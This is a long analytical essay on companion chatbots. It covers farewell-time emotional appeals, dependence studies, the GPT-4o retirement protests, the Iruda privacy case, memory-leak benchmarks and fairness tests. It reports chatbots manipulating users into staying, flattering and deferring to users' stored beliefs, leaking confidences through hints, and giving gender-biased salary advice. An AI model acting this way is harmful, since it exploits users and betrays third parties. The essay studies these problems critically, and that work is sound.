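Correctly guessing that a user is a teenager helps only if the teenagers' version is safe. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after extensive testing in which it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

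### What happens when the user says goodbye

A user who says goodbye has clearly stated a wish to end the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion chatbot and then sent a preset farewell. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but no human user was leaving. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the farewell contained an emotional appeal to stay. Most often, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it claimed that it would suffer or described itself holding the user back.

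To test whether such appeals work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five appeals modelled on those in the apps. After the ordinary goodbye, people sent another 0.23 messages and stayed another 16 seconds on average. All five appeals kept them longer. The most effective appeal promised "one more thing" before the user left, and people who received it sent another 3.6 messages and stayed another 98 seconds. The abstract's claim that appeals increased engagement "up to 14×" fits only the number of messages, since the time rose about sixfold.

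Curiosity helped explain the effect of the withheld remark, and anger explained part of the extra writing after every kind of appeal. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. In about 75% of 250 conversations that continued after an appeal, people repeated that they were leaving, often politely.

The researchers told these participants when to say goodbye, so the participants had not decided to leave. They had also chatted with the bot for only 15 minutes, but the trick seems to work without a relationship. In a repeat of the study with 1,160 people, the withheld remark worked as well after five minutes as after 15.

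### Does the way companies earn money explain the appeals?

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, paid extras and advertising, so their owners have a reason to keep users. De Freitas and colleagues found the following pattern:

| App | Shows advertisements | Sells paid extras | Farewells answered with an emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
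| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

Flourish fits the theory that money drives the appeals, but it is a single app and the only one of the six built for wellness. Among the other five, advertising does not predict appeals well, since Chai shows advertisements and made the fewest. Outsiders also cannot tell from the replies whether anyone designed them. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction could produce a clingy goodbye without being instructed to, and users write many of the characters on Character.ai.

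The company's financial incentive also depends on how it charges. If customers pay a flat monthly fee, each extra message adds to the company's computing costs. The company then gains from keeping Nora subscribed, but not necessarily from keeping her chatting at midnight. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure revenue, so it is an assumption that an extra minute of chat after a user says goodbye makes money.

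Another 1,137 people read one of the replies and said how they would react. Pleading or physical restraint made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it. The promise of one more thing did not, even though people recognised it as manipulative. This promise, which held users longest, was therefore also among the least likely to drive them away. A company that tested many farewells and kept the one with the best figures could end up using it without anyone intending to manipulate users.

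### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Dependence takes time to develop, so an extra minute of use does not amount to it. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or harmful use.

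People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after allowing for their earlier scores. But the researchers did not assign the amount of time, so a bad month may have led people to chat more. There was also no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the slight falls in average loneliness and in contact with other people. Most participants were light users, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and their dependence after the first week averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

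Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those assigned the engaging voice became less dependent than those who typed, and those assigned personal topics became less dependent than those who chose their own. Making a chatbot colder and keeping it off personal subjects may therefore not reduce dependence. However, people with the engaging voice chose to use it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so comparing people at equal usage loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users.

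In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested how chatbots respond to users who treat them as companions. From Reddit posts about AI companionship, they identified 31 types of user behaviour, such as giving the chatbot a name or preferring it to people, and used models to write 368 test messages. Four models available in mid-2025 answered each message once. Another model graded whether each reply encouraged companionship or set a boundary, for instance by mentioning that the chatbot was software or suggesting that the user turn to a friend. All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries.

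Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken just when users are most vulnerable, but their results support this only for some models. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused to be treated as a person when users expressed love, but rarely set boundaries when they disclosed distress. With distressed users, o3-mini and Phi-4 set more boundaries than the other two models. The grading is also debatable, because a follow-up question can count as an attempt to retain the user, even though good listeners ask them too. INTIMA tests only single turns, so it cannot show whether any of these replies made someone dependent.

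### Handing over one's judgement

Sharma and colleagues looked for weakened self-direction in real use. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The models checked whether each conversation might lead users to form false beliefs, let the chatbot judge right and wrong for them, or let it make decisions that depended on their values.

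Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). The rate including moderate cases of any kind was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. A companion app, where hardly anyone writes software, could have a much higher overall rate.

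Some of the conversations about relationships resemble Nora's. In these, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, or wrote personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and messages, and seldom objected to them. In one group of about 50 cases, people who had sent such messages often regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

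Most of the figures measure the potential for harm, not harm itself. For example, a firm verdict may help someone whose partner is abusive. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since the researchers could detect regret only if the user came back to the same conversation to express it.

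The company would not have learned of the problem from users' ratings. Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which they had already come to believe something false. Ratings were below average only where users had acted on the chatbot's advice or script, often with signs of regret. A company that trains on ratings could therefore weaken its users' judgement even if it earns nothing from longer conversations. In a test on 360 invented conversations, Anthropic's own reward model made the problem neither worse nor better.

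### Teenagers who want to stop

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues collected 318 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. The teenagers described losing sleep, doing worse at school, and going back to the chatbot after trying to stop. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", so the count can't be used to estimate how common such problems are. But the posts do show that someone who is free to close a chatbot at any time can still, by their own account, be unable to stay away.

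Some teenagers stopped using the platform when they noticed the harm or when life offline became more interesting. Others left after it introduced restrictions that annoyed them. Those restrictions went against what the users wanted at the time, but may have helped them do what they wanted on reflection. Character.AI went further in November 2025, when it began to restrict open-ended chat for everyone under 18.

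The larger study by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi covered 3,930 posts that probably came from teenagers. It reports more benefits, as users also described finding comfort, exploring who they were and rehearsing difficult conversations. They still felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

### The case for letting people choose

Many adults value these attachments. For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30. Users liked that the chatbot was always available and never lost patience, and some were deeply attached to it but denied that it had real human qualities. People who had given up their chatbot in distress would not have qualified for the survey. De Freitas and colleagues also cite their earlier research, in which AI companions eased loneliness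 by making people feel heard.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those who used it more intensively reported higher well-being, whereas heavier users in the ChatGPT study did worse. But the 11.8% who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the rest, particularly if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to seek companionship from it, so their loneliness may have come before their use of the chatbot. A single survey cannot show whether they would have been worse off without it.

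Adults may be entitled to accept whatever risks companionship carries. People devote time to novels, demanding religions and unhappy marriages without having to prove that these improve their well-being. An outsider who calls an attachment harmful has to assume that it displaces something the person would value more, and the person is usually better placed to judge that. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to defer to others. They also warn that an AI system can disempower users by substituting its own values for theirs, however well intended this is. A chatbot that keeps telling a contented user to make friends could be disempowering in this way.

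A user's attachment to an AI companion can shape the judgement they would use to assess it. Love for another person does this too, but no company can adjust a human partner to make them harder to leave. One reasonable test would be to ask users how much they want to use a companion after several days without it, and then let them set binding limits. A companion's appeals to stay when a user says goodbye are hard to defend on either view, because the user has just said they want to leave.

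### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced this conflict when it retired GPT-4o, the model behind the flattering update. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying subscribers after protests. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still picked it on any given day. But that percentage covers all users, most of whom had no access to the model, and 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is still several hundred thousand people.

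Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the campaign, known as Keep4o, as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It also mentions a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead users to resist its retirement. If so, the protest was a symptom of dependence, and giving in would have made the dependence worse.

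The protesters' own posts only partly support this reading. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of them and found signs of attachment in 402, or 27%. Other posts came from people who had built their work around the model and lost it without warning in August 2025. Paying customers objected that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose their tools. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined about 57,000 posts and found that the largest group, 30%, dealt with users' experiences of GPT-4o and their trust in the company.

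People may also hide an attachment when others see it as a problem. On 15 July 2026, at least two large Chinese platforms removed the AI companions that users had created, as a rule against inducing emotional dependence took effect. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), or "My AI lover disappeared this summer", describes users who complained, sued, and insisted that they were not emotionally dependent and were only defending their digital intellectual property. The rule banned virtual partners for minors, but adults lost theirs too. One of them, Cheng Yu, runs a hotpot restaurant and used to message her companion when she finished work at around one in the morning. A month after it vanished, she was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and did not notice.

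Withdrawing a companion thus ends one form of dependence but causes the distress that makes dependence harmful. Milder changes can have a similar effect. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved after their companion received a personality update. Longer notice and a way to transfer conversations would probably reduce the distress, but some of the Chinese users refused to move their data because they felt the companion would no longer be the same.

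The Keep4o campaign was still active in October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it without the company. This would give users as much choice as they could ask for, but it would also end operator control. OpenAI could no longer correct or withdraw the model, which it had already had to fix once because it flattered people.

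## Why does consent fail to protect what people tell a chatbot?

The companion chatbots that users campaigned to keep also store months or years of their private conversations. The usual privacy check is whether users agreed to let a company collect and use these records. Some companies never properly ask, as with the Korean chatbot Iruda. But even when people give valid consent, what they confided can end up where they never meant it to go.

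### The Iruda case

Iruda was a companion chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it on Facebook Messenger within a month of its release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Its maker, Scatter Lab, had trained it on about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. The messages came from some 600,000 users of two other Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. Unlike today's chatbots, Iruda picked its replies from a database of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent, so a user could receive a line that a real person had written to someone else.

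In January 2021, users complained about Iruda's slurs and leaks of personal information. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reports that the chatbot answered a question about lesbians with "disgusting" and one about Black people with "creepy". Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service, but insisted that it had stayed within its privacy policy and removed names, phone numbers and addresses from the data.

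South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission disagreed. It found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt these details in the training messages. Scatter Lab had relied on a clause about "New Service Development" in the two apps' login terms, but the commission judged the clause too vague for users to foresee that their chats would be used to build a chatbot. The company had also posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. On 28 April 2021, the commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations.

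Users also sued Scatter Lab, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered the company to pay each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025). Scatter Lab had argued that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data, by replacing or removing identifying details, and that the training counted as scientific research, which needs no consent. The court rejected both defences, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court’s Civil Division)*. Scatter Lab has appealed.

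The fine came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages the company had used. If all 600,000 had received the lowest damages award, the company would have owed 60 billion won, roughly 580 times the fine. Only people who sue can collect, but damages on this scale would give a company much more reason to ask for consent properly.

The general principles cover all of these problems. An ordinary privacy review would have flagged the vague clause and the names left in the data, and a routine search of the output for slurs would have found the rest. But even perfect consent from the 600,000 users would have covered only their side of the conversations, because the people they were writing to had not agreed to anything.

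### What people reveal without deciding to

People agree to a chatbot's terms before they know what they will tell it, because each question depends on their last answer. With a form, they could read all the questions before answering any. *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo, 2024) applies the legal scholar Daniel Solove's list of privacy harms to chatbots. One of these harms is interrogation, which in a chat can mean that users feel compelled to answer questions they would rather not answer.

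People reveal a lot of personal information to chatbots. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analyzed the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A model labeled 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information, and the median user's first such message came within the first 14% of their history. The study did not compare chats with forms, so it cannot show how much of this information a form would also have collected.

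A model can also infer what people leave out. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users stated their age, sex, religion or similar facts, then asked an open-weight model to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the right cases and avoiding false ones. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Country was probably the easiest to guess, since someone who writes in Portuguese is unlikely to live in Pakistan. The paper's introduction describes removing place names too, but in the methods section they use that step only to count disclosures, so some place names may have remained.

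Wrong guesses also matter. The model misidentified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. An advertiser or insurer who bought such profiles would learn true things about some users and believe false things about others, and none of the users would have agreed to the guesses or had a chance to correct them.

### Facts about people who never agreed

Suppose Eva once told Nora in confidence that she takes antidepressants, and Nora mentions this to the chatbot while explaining the quarrel. Nora has accepted the terms, but Eva has not, and she cannot use her rights to see, correct or delete the information because she does not know the company has it.

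Researchers call this problem interdependent privacy, since one person's privacy depends on what others share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise it, using 97 invented situations involving things like group photos, contact lists and shared chats. Six of the eight models scored above 90% at recognising that the information belonged to several people. But seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate.

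The first result is weaker than it looks because the correct answer to the ownership question was always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. All eight models were fairly old open-weight models, and newer ones may do better. Still, a chatbot that can detect that a message concerns several people but cannot identify them is of little use to Eva.

### Contextual integrity

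Consent treats information as something its owner can release. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a different account, called contextual integrity, in which information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, even though the information is the same.

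Judging a flow of information means asking what kind of information it is, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms. Hussain and colleagues call these terms the transmission principle. In the invented case, Eva tells Nora about her own medication on the condition that Nora keeps it to herself. The next table shows what happens to the information after that.

| Where the information goes | What changes | Does Nora's consent cover it? | Does it fit the terms on which Eva told her? |
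|---|---|---|---|
| Into the chat | A company now holds it | Yes | Arguable, since people often ask outsiders for advice about relatives |
| Into memory | It can reappear in a later task, such as a message to an aunt | Yes, she switched memory on | No, if it reaches the aunt |
| Into advertising | The purpose is now to sell something | Yes, if she accepted terms that allow it | No |
| Into training | It may influence a model that strangers use | Yes, if she accepted terms that allow it | No, unless nobody can recover it |
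| To a court | Judges and lawyers can read it | A court does not need it | Only if the case really depends on it |

Contextual integrity explains why a valid consent form can leave people feeling betrayed. Nora's agreement covers nearly every row, but most of those rows break the terms on which Eva spoke. The theory does not settle every case, however. Chatbots are new, so people may not agree on the norms for confiding in one, and a company could try to change those norms by getting users accustomed to something they once disliked.

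### Where the conversations go

What people tell a chatbot first moves into its memory, mostly without their asking. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people, mainly in Europe and the United States. For 96% of the entries, the user's message contained no request to remember anything, though the researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and may have missed requests phrased differently. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information such as health details unless a user explicitly asked. Even so, 35% of participants had health information in memory, and about half of all entries recorded something about a person's state of mind, such as a fear of failure. Users can read and delete these entries, but only after ChatGPT has made them.

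Advertising changes the purpose of a conversation. Zaman and Garimella describe chatbots moving from subscriptions towards advertising, with sponsored placements and behavioural targeting. Outside companies can also receive chats when no advertisement appears. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) compared the privacy policies of 20 chatbots with the data they actually sent. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some of the companies that received user data but omitted Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service that received the text of conversations in readable form. Users who had not been told about Clarity could not give informed consent to sharing their conversations with it. Claude and OpenRouter listed a broad set of the outside companies on their websites. Private or temporary chat modes reduced the data sent to outside companies, but most notices for these modes did not mention tracking.

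Training is harder to reverse. Character.AI says in its documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions, which may contain personal information (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Jones points out that deleting a chat does not remove what a model has learned from it, and that people can sometimes recover personal details from a trained model. US regulators have therefore required companies to destroy models in some cases. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission made WW International and its Kurbo programme destroy data from children under 13 and the models built with it.

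Zaman and Garimella note that chat logs are now also kept under court order. Most people accept that a court may need one person's messages for one dispute. But an order that covers millions of conversations also preserves those of people who have nothing to do with the case, including some they thought they had deleted.

Bankruptcy is another way that private conversations can reach other companies, and few Character.AI users would have considered it. The company filed for protection from its creditors on 12 October 2026 and offered its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or licence. Disney made the opening bid for some of the assets. Another bidder offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities in exchange for assets outside Disney's bid. The auction was due on 1 December. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia objected, and on 20 November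 they asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it. By then, the government official who oversees bankruptcy cases had appointed a privacy ombudsman.

According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer of user chats. That may be correct as a matter of consent, but when consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist, it promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". Users who believed such a promise spoke with the expectation of a therapist's confidentiality, whatever the policy allowed. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), is quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly* describing bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge".

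### Can models keep a confidence?

Some of these flows depend on company policy, but a model with memory also selects which information to include whenever it writes to someone for the user. Since late 2025, researchers have tested how well the information models include in these messages suits the context.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models using ten invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each. The models had to complete tasks for these people, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. Each fact was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. A fact counted as leaked if the model revealed it in even one of five attempts at any task where it was inappropriate.

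By this measure, GPT-5 leaked 25.1% of the facts, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked 44.4%, and the worst model, Qwen-3 32B, leaked 69.1%. GPT-4o leaked only 14.8%, but partly because it shared less overall: it passed on just 44% of the facts that the tasks required. GPT-5 had leaked only 0.1% of the facts after one task, so a test of a single message would have found almost no leaks. The share rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and reached 25.1% when the researchers repeated the tasks.

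The researchers counted only clear cases, but they used GPT-5 to decide which facts were appropriate to share, which may have improved GPT-5's score. The models are also more than a year old.

A memory can intrude even when only the user reads the reply. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by giving them stored facts about a user along with a question on an unrelated subject. An irrelevant memory distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers had searched for combinations that cause models to fail and counted a failure if any of three replies went wrong. Memory also encouraged sycophancy. When the stored facts included the user's beliefs or self-image, even GPT-5.2 deferred to them in 59% of cases, and the median was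 about 98%. The chatbot's stored note about Nora's painful relationship with her sister could have had this effect too.

When Pulipaka and colleagues filtered memories more strictly, admitting only those that closely matched the question, irrelevant intrusions fell from 50% to zero. But the models then failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 97% of cases, up from 20%. Such strict filtering keeps a chatbot from bringing up personal details where they don't belong, but it also removes most of the benefit people want when they switch memory on.

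The newest test, *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), shows that a model can reveal a secret without stating it. The researchers had models answer routine messages for users with a sensitive condition or circumstance, such as diabetes, pregnancy or debt. In one example, the reply to a travel coordinator never mentions diabetes, but it asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, so the coordinator can easily guess. Another model then read each reply and was allowed up to three guesses about the sender. The researchers measured the leak as the rate of correct guesses minus the rate when the replying model's memory contained nothing sensitive.

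| Model | Stated the fact: no privacy instruction | Reader could guess it: no privacy instruction | Stated the fact: told not to overshare | Reader could guess it: told not to overshare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
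| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

A one-line instruction in the system prompt almost entirely stopped three of the models from naming the fact, but many of the clues remained. More reasoning before the reply did not reliably help. Removing words such as "diabetes" from the stored records did not reliably help either, because the model could still infer the condition from a list of supplies. Every reply in the test could have met the user's stated needs without revealing the secret, for instance by asking whether the room has a fridge without saying why.

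The percentages probably overstate the risk from one message. A case counted as a leak if any of five drafts gave the fact away, and the reader, unlike a busy hotel clerk, was told to look for private facts. But an employer who receives such messages for years has many chances to notice a pattern.

Developers may also make the problem worse when they try to make models more useful. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model trained to be more helpful can start disclosing sensitive memories unprompted where they do not belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

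### When safety requires someone to read the chats

The simplest protection would be to neither store conversations nor let anyone look at them, but this conflicts with other requirements of the principles. A company must analyse what users write to notice when one is in crisis, which some laws now require. To estimate a user's age from conversation, it must analyse adults' conversations too. And somebody must keep a record so that the company can show what its chatbot wrote, or a harmed user can prove it in court.

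Crisis detection affects many people who are not in crisis. OpenAI estimates that about 150 in every 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These error rates are invented, but they would be good. Out of 100,000 users, the detector would flag 135 correctly and about 999 by mistake. If staff read the flagged chats, they would see the private conversations of about seven people who were not planning suicide for each one who was.

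That may be justified to save lives, but someone who learns that staff may read the conversation might say nothing. How many people would stay silent probably depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged, such as whether the chatbot offers a helpline number or someone calls the police.

Contextual integrity is more useful here than consent. Most people accept that a doctor may break a confidence to prevent a death, so passing information from a chat to a trained crisis worker can fit the norms even without the user's prior agreement. Giving the same information to an advertiser violates those norms regardless of consent. A company could therefore use a crisis flag only to alert a crisis worker, store it apart from the user's other data, and delete it soon afterwards. But the flag is itself sensitive health information, and a list of teenagers who have talked about suicide could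 be sold if the company goes bankrupt.

Checking age raises a similar difficulty. Scatter Lab faced accusations of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, because its services did not check users' ages. To check, it would have had to ask everyone for more personal information or infer their ages from their messages.

Evidence is the hardest to reconcile with privacy, because deleting a chat protects the user but also destroys the proof. Character.AI still faces several lawsuits, as Phillips notes, and the chats that the states want to keep out of the sale may include some that the plaintiffs need. A court can have an independent party hold the records, so that they are available as evidence but not for sale. Nobody arranges this in an ordinary family quarrel. Eva might reasonably want the company to delete every mention of her medication, but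 also to keep the conversation so that she can find out what the chatbot told her sister about her.

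## Can a chatbot treat all users alike and still be unfair?

The fairness check covers only whether a chatbot treats its users alike. Nora's chatbot passed because a user of another sex, faith or dialect would have received the same answers. But the same treatment can hurt some users far more than others, and it does not protect people who aren't users, such as Eva.

### Fairness when a system decides

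Researchers first developed fairness measures for systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Under demographic parity, also called statistical parity, a system accepts the same share of each group. Under equal error rates, it wrongly rejects the same share of qualified people in each group and wrongly accepts the same share of unqualified people.

Suppose a program screens 100 job applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Fewer people in group B are qualified, perhaps because fewer could afford the training.

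| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants invited | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 70 |
| Unqualified applicants invited | 4 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
| All applicants invited | 52 | 31 |

The error rates are equal, but the program invites 52% of group A and 31% of group B. To make the invitation rates equal, the employer could invite another 21 people from group B. Only six qualified people remain there, so at least 15 of the 21 would be unqualified. The program would then wrongly accept at least 31% of unqualified people in group B, but only 10% in group A.

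This conflict is general. If a share p of a group is qualified, and the program accepts a share t of its qualified members and a share f of its unqualified members, it accepts f + p(t − f) of the whole group. When t and f are the same for two groups, their overall acceptance rates match only if p is also the same, or if t equals f, which means the program accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Otherwise, someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters more.

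Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a CV gets several paragraphs, not a yes or no, and there is no agreed right answer against which to count errors. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study from OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) point out that demographic parity applies only when a system makes a classification decision. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness to the user, as opposed to fairness to people whom a system ranks or screens.

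### Changing only the name

Researchers can test whether a chatbot treats users differently by sending it the same message twice, changing only a cue to the user's identity, and comparing the replies. Social scientists have long tested employers this way. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented applications, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

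ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats in 2024, often through its memory feature. Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million real English messages, sorted them into 66 tasks such as writing a story or giving career advice, and had models answer them as if they came from users with different names. They used only opening messages, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, without being told which was which. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

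Chatbots vary their replies at random, so if a request gets different replies under a woman's name and a man's, that single pair is weak evidence of bias. One real user asked about projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model gives the education answer to a share a of women and b of men. A random pair then fits the stereotype, with education for the woman and engineering for the man, with probability a(1 − b), and reverses it with probability (1 − a)b. Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the second rate from the first, which leaves a − b. If both shares are 50%, the name makes no difference. A quarter of the pairs still fit the stereotype, but another quarter reverse it, so the net score is zero.

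Across random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks. The old GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% on stories, but the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The replies did not differ significantly in accuracy or clarity by sex or race. Reinforcement learning, which includes the preference training that can reward flattery, also reduced stereotypes. Models that had not yet gone through it were roughly 3 to 12 times as biased.

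The results for race are less certain. GPT-4o's ratings correlated strongly with those of human raters for gender (0.86), but only weakly for comparisons of Hispanic and white names (0.34).

OpenAI used a version of this test on GPT-5.6, with more than 600 prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an older model. The user gives a name, the chatbot greets the user, and the user asks for something like a fairy tale. OpenAI compares only male and female names. It considers the prompts about ten times as hard as typical ones, so it divides the score by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use.

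### Small differences in advice

A chatbot can do well on tests for stereotypes and still advise men and women differently. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent models 86,000 requests for help negotiating a job offer. In the larger of their two experiments, they gave four models identical qualifications with either a male or female name and matching pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594.

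The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation assistance higher for men, although no request mentioned children or any preference. The pattern closely matched 500 American adults' ratings of whether each item was typical of a caregiver or a breadwinner.

Few users could notice this. If the salary figures follow a bell curve, the reported effect sizes mean that a randomly chosen man would get a higher recommendation than a randomly chosen woman 54% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. A rater comparing two plausible salaries a few thousand dollars apart might well see no stereotype, which may be one reason OpenAI found so little in its test. Another possible reason is that OpenAI averaged over all kinds of chats, including many where the user's sex could hardly matter.

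However, the direction of the bias differs between studies. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models recommended higher salaries for women than for men, and lower salaries for non-white applicants than for white applicants. It tested identity markers in the user's writing, whereas Born and colleagues used names and pronouns or had the user state their gender.

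That difference in method may matter a great deal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled that a user was Black or white through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. The correct advice never depended on race.

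The models treated Black and white users almost identically on average when names or earlier conversations signalled race. They often treated them differently when the cue was dialect or a stated identity, and in GPT-5.2's legal advice some cues favoured Black users while others favoured white users. The type of cue changed the answers more than the race it signalled did. A developer who tests only names could therefore report that a model is fair when a dialect test would have shown a gap.

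### Dialect and language

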